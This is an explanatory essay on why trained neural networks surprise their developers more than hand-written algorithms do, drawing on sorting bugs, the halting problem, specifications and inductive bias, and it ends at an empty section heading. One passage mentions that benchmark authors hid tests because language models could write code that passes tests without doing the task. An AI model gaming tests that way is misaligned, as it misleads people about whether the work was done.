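# Why learned programs surprise their developers when hand-written algorithms do not

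## What is the difference between writing a program and training one?

A computer program is a procedure that a machine follows to turn inputs into outputs. For most of the history of computing, programs were hand-written, meaning that a programmer chose each step and typed it out in a programming language. In machine learning, a developer instead collects examples of the desired behaviour, picks a mathematical formula with a great many adjustable numbers, and has a computer adjust the numbers until the formula's outputs agree with the examples. The resulting procedure is a learned program, the kind that today's chatbots and image recognisers run on.

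Learned programs have a reputation for surprising their developers. In 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, contrasted generative AI with a food delivery app. The app lets a customer tip the driver because somebody programmed it to, he said, but nobody knows precisely why a generative AI system picks one word over another. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the company's work in similar terms: "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge". Amodei probably overstates how predictable ordinary software is, since bugs surprise programmers too. But the two ways of making a program do differ, and two small examples show where.

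### Writing a sorting function

An algorithm is a finite procedure that states every step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* collects several stricter definitions. The most detailed is by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who requires that an algorithm stop after finitely many steps, that every step be unambiguous, and that each operation be basic enough for a person to carry out with pencil and paper. The algorithm may take inputs and give outputs.

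A specification states what a program must do and leaves open how. If a program and its specification disagree, the program is the one at fault. For sorting, the specification might read: return the same items that came in, in ascending order. Many algorithms satisfy it. A programmer who settles on insertion sort, which is roughly how people arrange a hand of cards, could write this in the language Python:

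```
def insertion_sort(a):
    a = list(a)
    for i in range(1, len(a)):
        x = a[i]
        j = i - 1
        while j >= 0 and a[j] > x:
            a[j + 1] = a[j]
            j = j - 1
        a[j + 1] = x
    return a
```

An insertion sort function takes each item in a list in turn, shifts every larger item on its left one place to the right, and puts the item in the gap. The programmer chose those steps and wrote them in ten lines of code.

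Suppose the programmer had typed `j > 0` instead of `j >= 0` in the sixth line. Given 5, 2, 9, 1, the function would return 5, 1, 2, 9. Everything except the first item is in order, which is a clue. The programmer steps through the code, watching the value of j, and sees that the loop stops before it checks the first item, which Python numbers 0. Restoring the missing `=` fixes the function for every list, and the programmer can explain both what went wrong and why the fix works.

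### Training a digit recogniser

Handwriting recognition is hard to program with explicit rules. Michael Nielsen's online textbook, *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, opens with this problem in the chapter "Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits". A 9 has a loop at the top and a vertical stroke at the bottom right, but anyone who tries to make that rule precise soon runs into too many exceptions, so Nielsen trains a neural network instead.

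A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results and another number called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. In the perceptron, an early kind of neuron, this function gives 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. Suppose a perceptron has two inputs that are each 0 or 1, a weight of −2 on both, and a bias of 3. It outputs 1 unless both inputs are 1, because only then is the sum below zero (−2 − 2 + 3 = −1). Weights can therefore take the place of instructions, and in a case this simple a person can choose them by hand. For training, Nielsen uses neurons whose output varies smoothly, so a slight change to a weight changes the output only slightly. In a perceptron, the same change might flip the output from 0 to 1 and disrupt later calculations that depend on it.

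Nielsen's network has 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image, a middle layer of 30 neurons, and 10 outputs, one for each digit. Its answer is the digit with the largest output. The network has 23,860 weights and biases, which all start at random values.

The training data are 50,000 scanned digits, each with a label giving the right answer. A loss function (Nielsen calls it a cost) boils the network's mistakes on these images down to one number:

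C = (1/2n) Σ ‖y(x) − a‖²

Here n is the number of images, y(x) is the set of ten outputs that the network should give for image x, and a is the set that it does give. The loss is near zero when the outputs match the labels on almost every image. Nielsen cares about how many digits the network gets right, but that number usually stays the same when a weight changes slightly, so the computer can't use it to work out which way to change the weight. The squared error serves as a stand-in because the computer can use it for this.

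Gradient descent is the method that lowers the loss. For each weight, the computer works out how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight grew slightly. The full list of these slopes is the gradient, ∇C. The computer then moves all the weights a small step downhill:

w → w − η∇C

The learning rate, η, sets the size of each step. Nielsen's program estimates the gradient from ten images at a time and goes through the whole data set 30 times, for a total of 150,000 rounds of adjustment. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes training as a search. The architecture, the number and arrangement of the neurons, defines a set of possible networks, one for every setting of the weights, and training searches this set for a network with a low average loss on the training data.

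A network can reach low loss on its training images by memorising them, so generalisation, the way a learned program behaves on inputs it did not train on, matters more. Nielsen tests it on 10,000 further images, handwritten by different people. The network reads 9,129 of them correctly after one pass through the training data, and 9,542 at its best. Its code is 74 lines long and contains no description of loops or strokes. Frontier models are far larger and use newer architectures, but Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026) point out in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* that they still rely on the same core ideas.

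Nielsen chose the architecture, the loss, the data and the learning rate, some of them by trying alternatives and keeping what scored best. Nobody chose the steps that tell a 4 from a 9. Gradient descent produced them, and they are recorded only in the 23,860 numbers. No single number contains the rule for recognising a 9. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, likewise argues that a network's ability to recognise cats belongs to the network as a whole and is not contained in any single neuron or layer.

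Tracing a fault is also different in a trained program. Even at its best the network misreads 458 of the test digits, and no single line can be corrected to fix them. A developer can add more examples of the troublesome shapes or change a setting, then train again and see whether the score goes up. Petricek (2020), in *Is deep learning a new kind of programming*, observes that a machine executes both sorts of program in much the same way, one instruction after another, so in principle anyone can follow every multiplication. But somebody knows, or once knew, why a puzzling line of ordinary code is there, whereas accounting for a weight would require going back through the entire training process. Even a gross mistake in the set-up can be hard to spot. When Nielsen raises the learning rate to 100, the network gets about 1,000 of the 10,000 images right, which is no better than guessing, and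 a newcomer could as easily blame the data, the architecture or the starting weights.

A recent experiment suggests that a neural network can be as legible as code if it is designed step by step, even though it is made of numbers instead of words. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, to write the weights of a small network that plays the video game Breakout, with no training and no tools. Astra planned what each neuron should compute and then chose the weights to match, setting all but 815 of the 20,486 to zero. Two language models then translated the weights into ordinary Python without running the network. Both translations picked the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. The written network is also far sparser than a trained one, which may explain some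 of its legibility.

A designed network can be much less accurate than a trained one. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a digit recogniser on the same terms, its networks averaged 49.6% accuracy, while a trained network of the same shape reached 96.7%. Astra's networks did worst on nines, recognising only about one in five.

### Three kinds of surprise

People say "the program surprised me" about different kinds of events. The simplest is an error, where the program doesn't meet its specification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a phone app that should block calls from call centres but starts blocking the owner's contacts.

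With an unforeseen consequence, by contrast, the program does exactly what its code states. Suppose the app refreshes its blacklist once a week, and a call centre gives up a blacklisted number, which the phone company then assigns to the owner's dentist. The app will block the dentist until the next refresh, as its code specifies, though nobody foresaw this case.

Training settles on a way of doing the job that no person picked. Nielsen guesses that each neuron in the middle layer of the digit network might detect one fragment of a digit, with four fragments together making a 0, but adds that the network need not work that way. Donner and colleagues give a similar warning, noting that networks find patterns that people recognise as features only afterwards. A network can score well on a test whether its procedure is one the developer would have approved of or an oddity that happens to work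 on the images at hand.

Once the dentist complains, a programmer can point to the rule that blocked the call. Pointing to the lines that carry out gradient descent would explain a misread 9 and a correctly read 9 equally well, along with anything else the network might have done. Calling an unchosen procedure an unforeseen consequence on a larger scale therefore explains very little, even though the trained weights do follow from the 74 lines, the data and the random starting values. The categories do overlap, since a misread 9 is both an error, judged by its label, and the product of a procedure nobody chose.

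Surprising abilities aren't necessarily harmful. One example is Astra's ability to write weights, which researchers at MIT, not OpenAI, first reported. Goworek and colleagues suspect it was a side effect of training for other skills, possibly long coding tasks, but this is a guess because they can't see how OpenAI trains its models. If they are right, it is an unintended competence, an ability that training produced although nobody aimed for it. It may turn out to be useful to people who want to inspect neural networks.

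### Turing's teacher and three candidate causes

Alan Turing (1950) anticipated much of this in the paper that proposed testing machines by whether they could pass for human in conversation. He estimated that sixty people might take fifty years to write a program good enough for the test, and suggested instead writing a simpler program, comparable to a child's mind, and educating it. The teacher of such a machine, he warned, would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", although still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In normal computing, by contrast, programmers aim for a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment, though Turing conceded that they achieve this only "with a struggle". He also described learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher or some other criterion, and thought that a very large number of solutions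 would probably do.

Those remarks contain three possible explanations of why learned programs surprise their developers. First, the loss or other criterion the teacher uses may capture only part of what the teacher wants, so a program can satisfy it and still misbehave. Second, training selects programs by search, and gradient descent keeps whatever lowers the loss, whereas a person who writes a step usually has a reason for it. Third, people who cannot read a program cannot notice an odd procedure before it produces an odd result.

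An incomplete criterion, a search and an unreadable result usually occur together, so it is hard to tell which one causes the surprises, but each would lead us to expect something different. If the cause is the criterion, a human programmer working from a vague brief should also produce surprising programs, and a complete specification should make learned programs much less surprising. If the cause is the search, surprises should persist even when the search returns short, readable code. If the cause is that nobody can read the result, most of the surprises should disappear when a network is legible, however it was produced.

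Some small networks are legible, including some produced by training. OpenAI researchers trained language models while forcing the great majority of the weights to be zero. In one model, they isolated the handful of connections that decide whether a piece of Python text should close with a single or a double quotation mark. Those connections detect which mark opened the text and copy it to the end. They still work when the rest of the model is removed, and the model fails at the task without them. Training found this mechanism by search, so search does not always produce unreadable programs. It is uncertain how far this extends, since the sparse models are much smaller than frontier ones and large parts of them remain unexplained. Stein and Raidl also distinguish not understanding what a finished network computes from not understanding how training got there. Someone who can follow every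 connection in the quotation-mark circuit may still have no idea why training built that particular circuit.

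## Do hand-written programs really not surprise their authors?

In her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, Ada Lovelace wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything", though it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. On this view, a hand-written program could hardly surprise its author.

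Turing answered Lovelace in his 1950 paper. He reported that machines took him by surprise "with great frequency", usually because he had calculated in a hurry, for instance by assuming that the voltages at two points in a circuit were equal when they weren't. He blamed the view that machines can't surprise us on a fallacy he thought was especially common among philosophers and mathematicians, the assumption that a mind which takes in a fact takes in all its consequences at the same moment. His reply is good but limited, because his examples don't rule out the possibility that a more careful author would avoid such surprises.

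### A checkers program that beat its author

In 1960 two researchers had the same argument in *Science*, this time about a program that learned. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a program to play checkers. It looked a few moves ahead and scored each position by adding up features of the board, such as control of the centre, each multiplied by a weight. Samuel supplied the list of features, and the program adjusted the weights as it played. In 1959 he reported that it could learn in eight or ten hours to play better than he did.

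The mathematician Norbert Wiener took programs like this as evidence that machines can go beyond the limitations of their designers. He granted that people may be able, in principle, to understand any machine they build. But understanding it might take far longer than the machine takes to act, so a warning could come too late to be useful. Samuel published a rebuttal a few months later. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, only what someone put in comes out. He argued that its apparent intentions are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down.

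Samuel and Wiener could both be right, because Samuel was mostly arguing about where a program's behaviour comes from and Wiener about how long it takes to work out what that behaviour will be. Samuel's phrase about putting things in also only partly describes his own program. He put in the features and the rule for changing the weights, but the weights came from the games. It was an early learned program inside a hand-written one, so its play can't show how predictable code is when a person writes every step. Searching and sorting routines are a fairer test, because programmers have studied them for decades and nothing in them learns.

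### Bugs in code that experts had checked

Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle, discarding the half that can't contain the item, and repeating. The code stores the two ends of the remaining stretch as `low` and `high`, and computes the middle as `(low + high) / 2`. Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* includes a version that Bentley proved correct and tested. In *Extra, Extra*, the software engineer Joshua Bloch (2006) described his shock at learning that it contained a bug, which was also in the version he had written for Java's standard library.

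The bug occurs when the program adds `low` and `high` to find the middle. As sysdesign-wiki's *Nearly All Binary Searches and Mergesorts are Broken* (2025) explains, the code stores whole numbers in 32 bits, so the largest it can hold is 2,147,483,647. A larger sum wraps round and becomes negative. If `low` is 1.2 billion and `high` is 1.5 billion, the middle should be 1.35 billion, but the computer gets −797,483,648 and looks for an item at a position that doesn't exist. This can only happen in a list of about a billion items or more, which is probably why the bug went unnoticed for some twenty years. The expression `low + (high - low) / 2` is mathematically equivalent but never exceeds the limit.

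According to Academia Sinica's *a survey of binary search*, Bloch's post started numerous discussions of whether the bug belongs to the algorithm or to the computer's integers. Factor Language Blog's *Nearly All Binary Searches and Mergesorts are Broken* (2006) blames the integers, and argues that correct code is even harder to write in a broken language. That seems fair to Bentley, whose proof holds for mathematical whole numbers. But it also means that the machine was running a procedure nobody had chosen, because for large inputs the plus sign didn't perform ordinary addition. Part of the behaviour of even a few lines of hand-written code comes from things the author did not write.

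TimSort is a more complicated case. Tim Peters wrote it for Python in 2002, and Java and Android later adopted it. It looks for stretches of the list that are already in order, called runs, and merges them. It keeps a separate list of the lengths of the runs it has yet to merge, and its design relies on each run being longer than the next one, and longer than the next two put together. The lengths then shrink so fast that a few dozen places are enough for any input, and the Java version reserved only that many.

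The code that enforces the rule checks only the end of the list. Suppose the lengths are 120, 80, 25 and 20, which obey the rule, and the next run has length 30. Since 25 is less than 20 + 30, TimSort merges the 25 and the 20, leaving 120, 80, 45 and 30. It then finds that 80 is more than 45 + 30 and stops checking, even though 120 is now less than 80 + 45, which breaks the rule. On rare inputs, enough of these violations build up that the list of lengths outgrows the space Java had reserved for it, and the program crashes.

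Testing and years of use had not revealed this. De Gouw and de Boer, who estimate that well over a billion devices and services use TimSort, say they tried to prove it correct and couldn't. They were using KeY, a program that checks proofs about Java code and finds nearly all of the steps itself. In *OpenJDK's Java.utils.Collection.sort() Is Broken*, de Gouw, Rot and colleagues (2015) worked out when the crash occurs, wrote a version without the bug that ran no slower, and used KeY to verify that the bug was gone. Python adopted the fix, although its version had still been sorting correctly. Java's developers kept the old code and allocated more space for the list of lengths. Auger, Jugé and colleagues (2018) found in *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort* that the Java version could still fail.

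Programmers can also be wrong about a program that works. Java has a second sorting routine, a form of quicksort, and Schmitt and Ulbrich (2017), in *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct*, proved that it sorts properly. They also found that a comment in its source code, stating a condition that supposedly holds on every pass through a loop, is false. *Is this the simplest (and most surprising) sorting algorithm ever?* (2021) presents a routine that seems plainly mistaken to most people who know how to sort:

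```
for i in range(n):
    for j in range(n):
        if a[i] < a[j]:
            a[i], a[j] = a[j], a[i]
```

The sorting algorithm's comparison looks backwards, and its inner loop goes over the whole list every time, yet it puts any list in ascending order. The first pass of the outer loop moves the largest item to the front, and each later pass inserts one more item in order among those before it, much as insertion sort does. A person chose every step and the code contains no errors, but most readers need a proof before they believe it works.

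### Ten rules and 47 million steps

Lovelace's defenders can discount bugs in sorting code, since a sufficiently careful programmer might have avoided them. Turing partly ruled out this defense in 1936, when he proved that no general method can solve the halting problem, which is to tell whether a program will ever stop.

The proof starts by assuming that somebody has written a function `halts(p, x)` that always correctly reports whether program p stops when given the input x. Anyone could then write a program, `contrary`, that takes a program p and uses `halts` to check whether p stops when given its own code. `contrary` loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When `contrary` is given its own code, it stops only if `halts` reported that it doesn't, and it runs forever only if `halts` reported that it stops. `halts` is wrong in both cases, so no such function can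 exist.

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from stopping to properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, then by Rice's theorem no method can decide for every program whether it has the property. Sorting correctly is one example. For any program P, one can write a function that first runs P, discards the result, and then sorts its input by insertion sort. That function sorts correctly if P stops, and never returns anything if P doesn't. A method for deciding which functions sort correctly would therefore also solve the halting problem.

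The theorems only rule out a single method that works for all programs. People can still prove things about a particular program, as Schmitt and Ulbrich did for quicksort. The theorems also don't single out learned programs. If anything, they apply more directly to ordinary code, because a network like Nielsen's digit recogniser always finishes after the same number of multiplications and has a finite number of possible inputs. In principle, a tester could answer any question about its behaviour by trying every image, but with 784 pixels in 256 shades there are about 10^1888 images, too many to try in practice.

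How far a few readable rules can run beyond anyone's foresight is clearest in the busy beaver problem, which the mathematician Tibor Radó posed in 1962. It concerns Turing machines, minimal computers that move along an endless tape of 0s and 1s, changing one symbol at a time. A table of rules states, for each internal state and each symbol, what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Radó asked how long such a machine can run on a blank tape before it stops, if it does stop. For five states the longest run comes from this table:

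| State | If the symbol is 0 | If the symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, go right, enter B | write 1, go left, enter C |
| B | write 1, go right, enter C | write 1, go right, stay in B |
| C | write 1, go right, enter D | write 0, go left, enter E |
| D | write 1, go left, enter A | write 1, go left, stay in D |
| E | write 1, go right, stop | write 0, go left, enter A |

The machine stops after 47,176,870 steps. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found this machine by computer search in 1989. It took until 2024 for an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, to finish proving that every other five-state machine either stops within that many steps or runs forever.

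A reader can work through any single step by hand, but the overall behavior isn't apparent from the table. Now and then the tape holds an unbroken row of 1s, with the machine in state A just to its left. If the row's length is 3k, where k is a whole number, the machine eventually turns it into a row of length 5k + 6. If the length is 3k + 1, the next row has length 5k + 9. If it is 3k + 2, the machine soon stops. Starting from a blank tape, the row grows to 6, then 16, 34, 64 and so on, up to 12,284, the first length in the series that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. With this description, a person can predict the outcome in fifteen lines of arithmetic instead of 47 million steps. But someone had to discover the description, and because the halting problem is undecidable, no method can find one for every machine. Wiener's point about time holds even for a ten-rule program that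 does no learning.

### Sorting with nobody in charge

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, makes the stronger claim that familiar algorithms have abilities nobody has noticed. He chose sorting to test this because the code is about six lines long and there is "nowhere to hide", as he says in Thoughtforms Life's *Mark Solms and Michael Levin discuss explicit and implicit behavioral drives*. In a living cell, by contrast, an undiscovered mechanism might always explain an unexpected ability.

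Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, began with three textbook methods. Bubble sort swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order until none are left. Insertion sort is the card-player's method. Selection sort finds the smallest remaining item and swaps it into the next free place. Normally one loop controls the entire list. Zhang and colleagues removed the loop and gave each number, which they call a cell, its own rule to follow:

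- A bubble cell compares itself with its neighbours and swaps if the order is wrong.
- An insertion cell waits until everything to its left is in order, then swaps leftwards past larger cells.
- A selection cell has a target position, at first the far left. If the cell there is larger, the two swap, and if it is smaller, the target moves one place to the right.

All three cell versions sort. For 100 cells, bubble sort took 2,448.8 swaps on average, insertion sort 2,482.8 and selection sort 1,095.5. The first two figures are close to the 2,475 pairs that are in the wrong order, on average, in a shuffled list of 100 numbers (100 × 99 ÷ 4). Swapping two out-of-order neighbours corrects exactly one pair, so the number of swaps needed is the same whether a central loop or the cells themselves do the swapping. Selection sort needed about 11 times as many swaps as its traditional version. When Zhang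 and colleagues counted comparisons as well as swaps, the traditional versions of bubble and insertion sort took 1.5 and 2.03 times as many steps as the cell versions, while the cell version of selection sort took 1.17 times as many as the traditional one.

The researchers then disabled some of the cells. These "frozen" cells either couldn't start a swap, though others could still move them, or couldn't move at all. The cell versions all ended with fewer errors than the traditional ones. Which cell version did best depended on whether other cells could move the frozen ones. With three frozen cells that others could move, bubble sort left an average of 2.64 errors and selection sort left 13.24. With three that couldn't move at all, selection sort did better, averaging 2.91 errors to bubble sort's 5.37.

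The arrays sometimes became less sorted before improving. Zhang and colleagues call this delayed gratification, and note that the code contains no instruction for it and doesn't even check whether a swap has worked. Their index, which compares each gain with the loss just before it, rose from 0.24 to 0.37 for bubble sort and from 1.1 to 1.19 for insertion sort as the number of frozen cells went from zero to three. Selection sort showed no clear trend. The traditional versions also showed delayed gratification, so it doesn't depend on the redesign.

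But how remarkable this is depends on how disorder is measured. The researchers count the places where a cell and its neighbour are out of order. The list 2, 4, 1, 3 has one such place, between the 4 and the 1. Bubble sort may swap them, giving 2, 1, 4, 3, which has two, so the list seems less sorted. Yet the number of pairs in the wrong order, adjacent or not, has fallen from three to two. Bubble and insertion sort only swap neighbours that are in the wrong order, so this second count never rises, whether or not some cells are frozen. The increase measured with frozen cells is real, but it isn't good evidence that these two methods give up progress to get round an obstacle.

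The result that most surprised Zhang and colleagues came from mixed arrays, in which they assigned the cells different sorting methods at random. The arrays still sorted themselves, and cells that shared a method tended to gather side by side while sorting, even though no cell can detect which method another one follows. The clustering score, which is the share of cells whose neighbours use the same method, starts at about 0.5, rises, and falls back to 0.5 once the numbers are in order. As a control, the researchers ran arrays in which both labels stood for the same method.

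| Methods in the array | Average swaps, 100 cells | Peak clustering | Peak in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 1,740.9 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Bubble and insertion | 2,476.0 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Selection and insertion | 1,534.8 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

Even in the controls, where the labels are meaningless, clustering peaks well above 50% at some point in a run. So when Levin compares the clustering with 50% in conversation, the effect looks larger than it is. Still, the difference from the controls is too consistent over 100 runs of each mix to be chance.

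Speed seems to account for most of the clustering, without any hidden affinity between cells. Zhang and colleagues propose that selection cells, which reach their places in fewer moves, arrive early and sit together until the slower cells catch up and separate them. To test this, they used 100 cells with only ten different values, so that cells with equal values could stay grouped by method even in a fully sorted list. The two mixes that included selection cells stayed clustered to the end. Clustering in the mix of bubble and insertion cells, which need about the same number of swaps, peaked early and then declined.

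Critics object that the experiment is no longer about sorting algorithms. In *Reaction to Michael Levin Part 3* (2026), an episode of his podcast, Brett Hall is sceptical of Levin's claim that these algorithms behave in ways nobody had spotted because "no one ever bothered to look". One listener, vladiim, credits Hall and argues in *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?* that once each element acts on its own rule, the researcher has built a new system of many agents. Vladiim adds that simple local rules were already known to produce complex patterns, as in the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells from 1970. In Thoughtforms Life's *Karl Friston, Adam Goldstein, and Michael Levin discuss active inference and algorithms*, Friston, a neuroscientist sympathetic to Levin's project, also sees a resemblance to the artificial-life games of the 1990s.

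In the same discussion, Levin says that the team added no code for checking progress or recognising other cells. "There's no magic", he says, and he and his colleagues likewise accept in the paper that everything they observed follows from the rules. They argue that people can explain such behaviour after seeing it but are bad at predicting it, and that knowing every part of a system can make people wrongly think they know what it will do.

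The objection is right about the clustering, which cannot occur in an ordinary sort because an ordinary sort uses only one method. The new program also adds timing to the cells' rules. Each cell runs as a separate thread, a strand of computation that takes turns with the others, and the operating system decides whose turn it is. Any clustering that depends on which cells move first therefore depends partly on this timing, which isn't in the six lines. But Zhang and colleagues wrote the new program too, rule by rule, and its behaviour still surprised them. That behaviour was a consequence of rules that people had chosen, and the rules explained it once somebody looked.

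### The contrast that survives

A program can surprise its author even if it uses no search or learning and isn't hard to read. Anyone could read TimSort's source code for more than a decade before de Gouw and colleagues found the fault, and finding it took a proof. That counts against the idea that surprises come mainly from programs people can't read, or at least against the hope that being able to read a program is enough, since somebody also has to check the right thing.

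The surprises from hand-written programs do seem narrower. Binary search tried to read an impossible array position, TimSort crashed, and the mixed arrays formed clusters that had no use and disappeared once the numbers were sorted. None of these programs turned out to have a skill it wasn't written to have. To make a sorting function also translate French, a programmer would have to write the translation code. Samuel's checkers program comes closest to having an ability beyond its author's, but its skill at the game came from the part that learned, and Samuel had been aiming for it.

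Hand-written code also comes with statements of what its parts are for. TimSort had a written rule about the lengths of the runs, so de Gouw and colleagues could compare the code with the rule, find the check that fell short, and prove that their repair worked for every list. The middle of a binary search is supposed to be a position between `low` and `high`, so a negative number is obviously wrong. But nobody stated what the seventeenth neuron in the middle layer of Nielsen's network should output for a given image, so when the network misreads a 9, a developer can't point to a particular step as the mistake.

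## What does a specification settle that training data leave open?

De Gouw and colleagues could prove their repair of TimSort correct because they had a statement of what the code should do. Specification theory covers how to write such statements and check programs against them. In *The Specification of 'Specification'*, Partridge and Galton (1995) catalogued the uses of the word "specification" in computing and found no agreed meaning that survives close scrutiny. For proofs about programs, however, one form of specification has been standard for decades.

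### Before and after the program runs

Tony Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* introduced the notation P {Q} R, now known as a Hoare triple. It means that if statement P is true before program Q starts, statement R will be true when Q finishes. Whoever runs the program has to ensure P, the precondition, and the programmer has to ensure R, the postcondition.

Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. In Python it would read:

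```
r = x
q = 0
while y <= r:
    r = r - y
    q = q + 1
```

For 17 divided by 5, r falls from 17 to 12, 7 and 2, while q counts the three subtractions. The postcondition is that x = r + y × q and r is smaller than y, so q is the quotient and r the remainder. Hoare proved this using the invariant x = r + y × q, a statement that stays true however often the loop repeats. It holds at the start, when r equals x and q is 0. Each pass subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q, which leaves r + y × q unchanged, and the loop stops only once r is smaller than y. The proof doesn't depend on the values 17 and 5, so it covers all whole numbers from zero up.

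If the divisor y is 0, the loop subtracts 0 forever, yet the triple still holds, because it only describes what is true if the program finishes. Hoare acknowledged that these rules can't show that a program finishes. A fuller specification would add the precondition that y is greater than 0 and require the program to finish.

The proof must also hold on the machine that runs the program. Hoare listed three ways a computer might handle a sum too large to store, including the wraparound that later broke binary search. He wrote that a proof that depends on one of them should state it as a precondition.

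Some of Hoare's rules describe when one program can replace another. A program that guarantees R also guarantees whatever follows from R, and one that works whenever P holds also works under any stricter condition. A programmer can therefore swap a routine for one that guarantees more or requires less, and code that relied only on the old guarantee will still be correct. Refinement repeats this kind of replacement from the specification to running code. A team might start with "return the same items in ascending order", add that tied items must keep their original order, choose insertion sort, and then write the Python. At each step someone makes a decision that they can record, and the new version permits only programs that the previous version also permitted.

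### An empty list is in order

A specification can easily leave something out. The obvious requirement for a sorting function is that no item in the output be larger than the next. If this were the only requirement, a function that always returned the empty list would count as a correct sort, as LiteratePrograms' *Insertion sort (ACL2)* points out, since an empty list has no items to compare. So would a function that always returned the list 1, 2, 3.

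The remedy is a second clause, which says that the output must be a permutation of the input, with the same items, each appearing the same number of times. The textbook chapter Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort* defines a correct sorting function f by both clauses together. For every list a:

f(a) is a permutation of a, and f(a) is sorted.

*Loop invariants* (2012) gives the same postcondition for a whole family of sorting algorithms: the output must be in order, and it must be a permutation of the input. For a list of numbers, only one output meets both conditions, so 3, 1, 3 must become 1, 3, 3.

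The second clause, that the output is a permutation of the input, is also the harder one to prove. *The AutoProof Verifier* (2015) describes a course project in which nine groups of students tried to verify sorting routines. All the groups except those with self-contradictory specifications proved that the output was sorted, but proving the permutation property was the main source of frustration.

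Specialists also leave gaps in their specifications. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) presents 12,504 formal specifications for testing whether language models can write code together with a proof that it is correct. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found a few that trivial programs could satisfy, in some cases because the human author hadn't captured the plain-language description.

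Even the two-clause version specifies only the output, so anyone who cares about speed has to add a clause about it. Without that clause, a function could satisfy the specification by trying every possible ordering of a list until it found the right one, which for ten items might take 3,628,800 attempts.

### Is the program wrong, or the description?

In *Computational Intention*, Turner (2020) argues that a sentence isn't a specification until somebody uses it as one. Turner's example is a mathematical definition: z is the greatest common divisor of x and y if z divides both and no larger number does. No program has to agree with this definition until a person decides that a certain program must, which makes it a specification. If the two disagree, the person keeps the definition and changes the program.

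Turner then imagines finding the same program on a scrap of paper, in an unfamiliar language. The finder runs it on several pairs of numbers and guesses that it computes the greatest common divisor. The definition of the greatest common divisor is now a theory of what the program does. If the next run contradicts it, the finder keeps the program and changes the theory.

Without a specification, it is hard to say what would count as a malfunction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an alternative view, on which a device's function is whatever it is physically able to do. On that view, a call-blocking app that started to block its owner's contacts would have gained a new function. A function that returns an empty list isn't malfunctioning either if its specification says only "in order", and any complaint from the client would be about the specification.

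For Nielsen's digit recogniser, the labels have the authority that Turner describes. If the network answers 4 for an image labelled 9, the network is wrong. But each label covers only one image. Statements about how the whole network operates are mostly theories in Turner's sense, including Nielsen's guess that the middle neurons detect fragments of digits. Nobody required the neurons to do that, so if the guess is wrong, the guess has to change. A trained network may therefore surprise its developer by contradicting a theory without violating any specification.

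A specification for sorting takes one line, but a complete specification for recognizing handwriting would have to define which of all possible images count as a 9. Nobody knows how to write that down, so Nielsen turned to training, which uses examples in place of the specification.

### Ten rows out of sixteen

Boolean functions with four inputs show exactly how much examples leave open. Each input is 0 or 1, and so is the output. The inputs have 2^4 = 16 possible combinations. A function assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 different functions.

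Suppose a developer labels ten of the rows. Each label eliminates half of the remaining functions, so after ten labels 2^6 = 64 are left, all of which match every labelled row. On any unlabelled row, 32 of them output 0 and 32 output 1. Counting the functions that fit therefore doesn't help predict the outputs for the six unlabelled rows.

Suppose the developer wants the program to follow the rule "copy the first input". Stating that rule would settle the answer for all 16 rows, but ten labelled rows might not. Another rule, "answer 1 if at least two inputs are 1", gives the same answer on 11 of the 16 rows. If the ten labelled rows all come from those 11, both rules fit them perfectly but disagree on five of the six remaining rows.

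Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied functions of seven binary inputs, whose truth tables have 128 rows. If 64 rows have labels, about 2 × 10^19 functions fit them all. A learner that picked one of these functions at random did no better than chance on the other 64 rows. Neural networks that also fitted every label did far better, provided that the target function was fairly simple.

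Both kinds of learner matched the labels perfectly, so the labels can't explain this difference. It comes from inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to settle on some solutions that fit the data rather than others. Part of the bias comes from the architecture, and part may come from the way training adjusts the weights. In these networks, it favoured functions with short descriptions. A learner needs some inductive bias, because without any it would be guessing about new inputs, but the bias helps only when it suits the task. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that no learner beats any other when performance is averaged over every possible target function.

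The bias also does not always lead to one answer. Mingard and colleagues trained the same network from 1,000 different sets of random starting weights, and it learned many different functions, all of which fit the training rows perfectly.

Examples are an equally weak criterion for judging ordinary code. A function could pass a test of a thousand lists by looking up the thousand sorted answers, and return the empty list for everything else. Bursuc and colleagues hid the example tests in their benchmark from the language models because a model could easily have written code that passed the tests and did nothing more.

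Testing a program on held-back examples, such as Nielsen's 10,000 test digits, will reveal whether it is just a lookup table. But these examples usually come from the same source as the training data, so a good score shows little about how the program will handle inputs from elsewhere.

### Fifty networks with the same score

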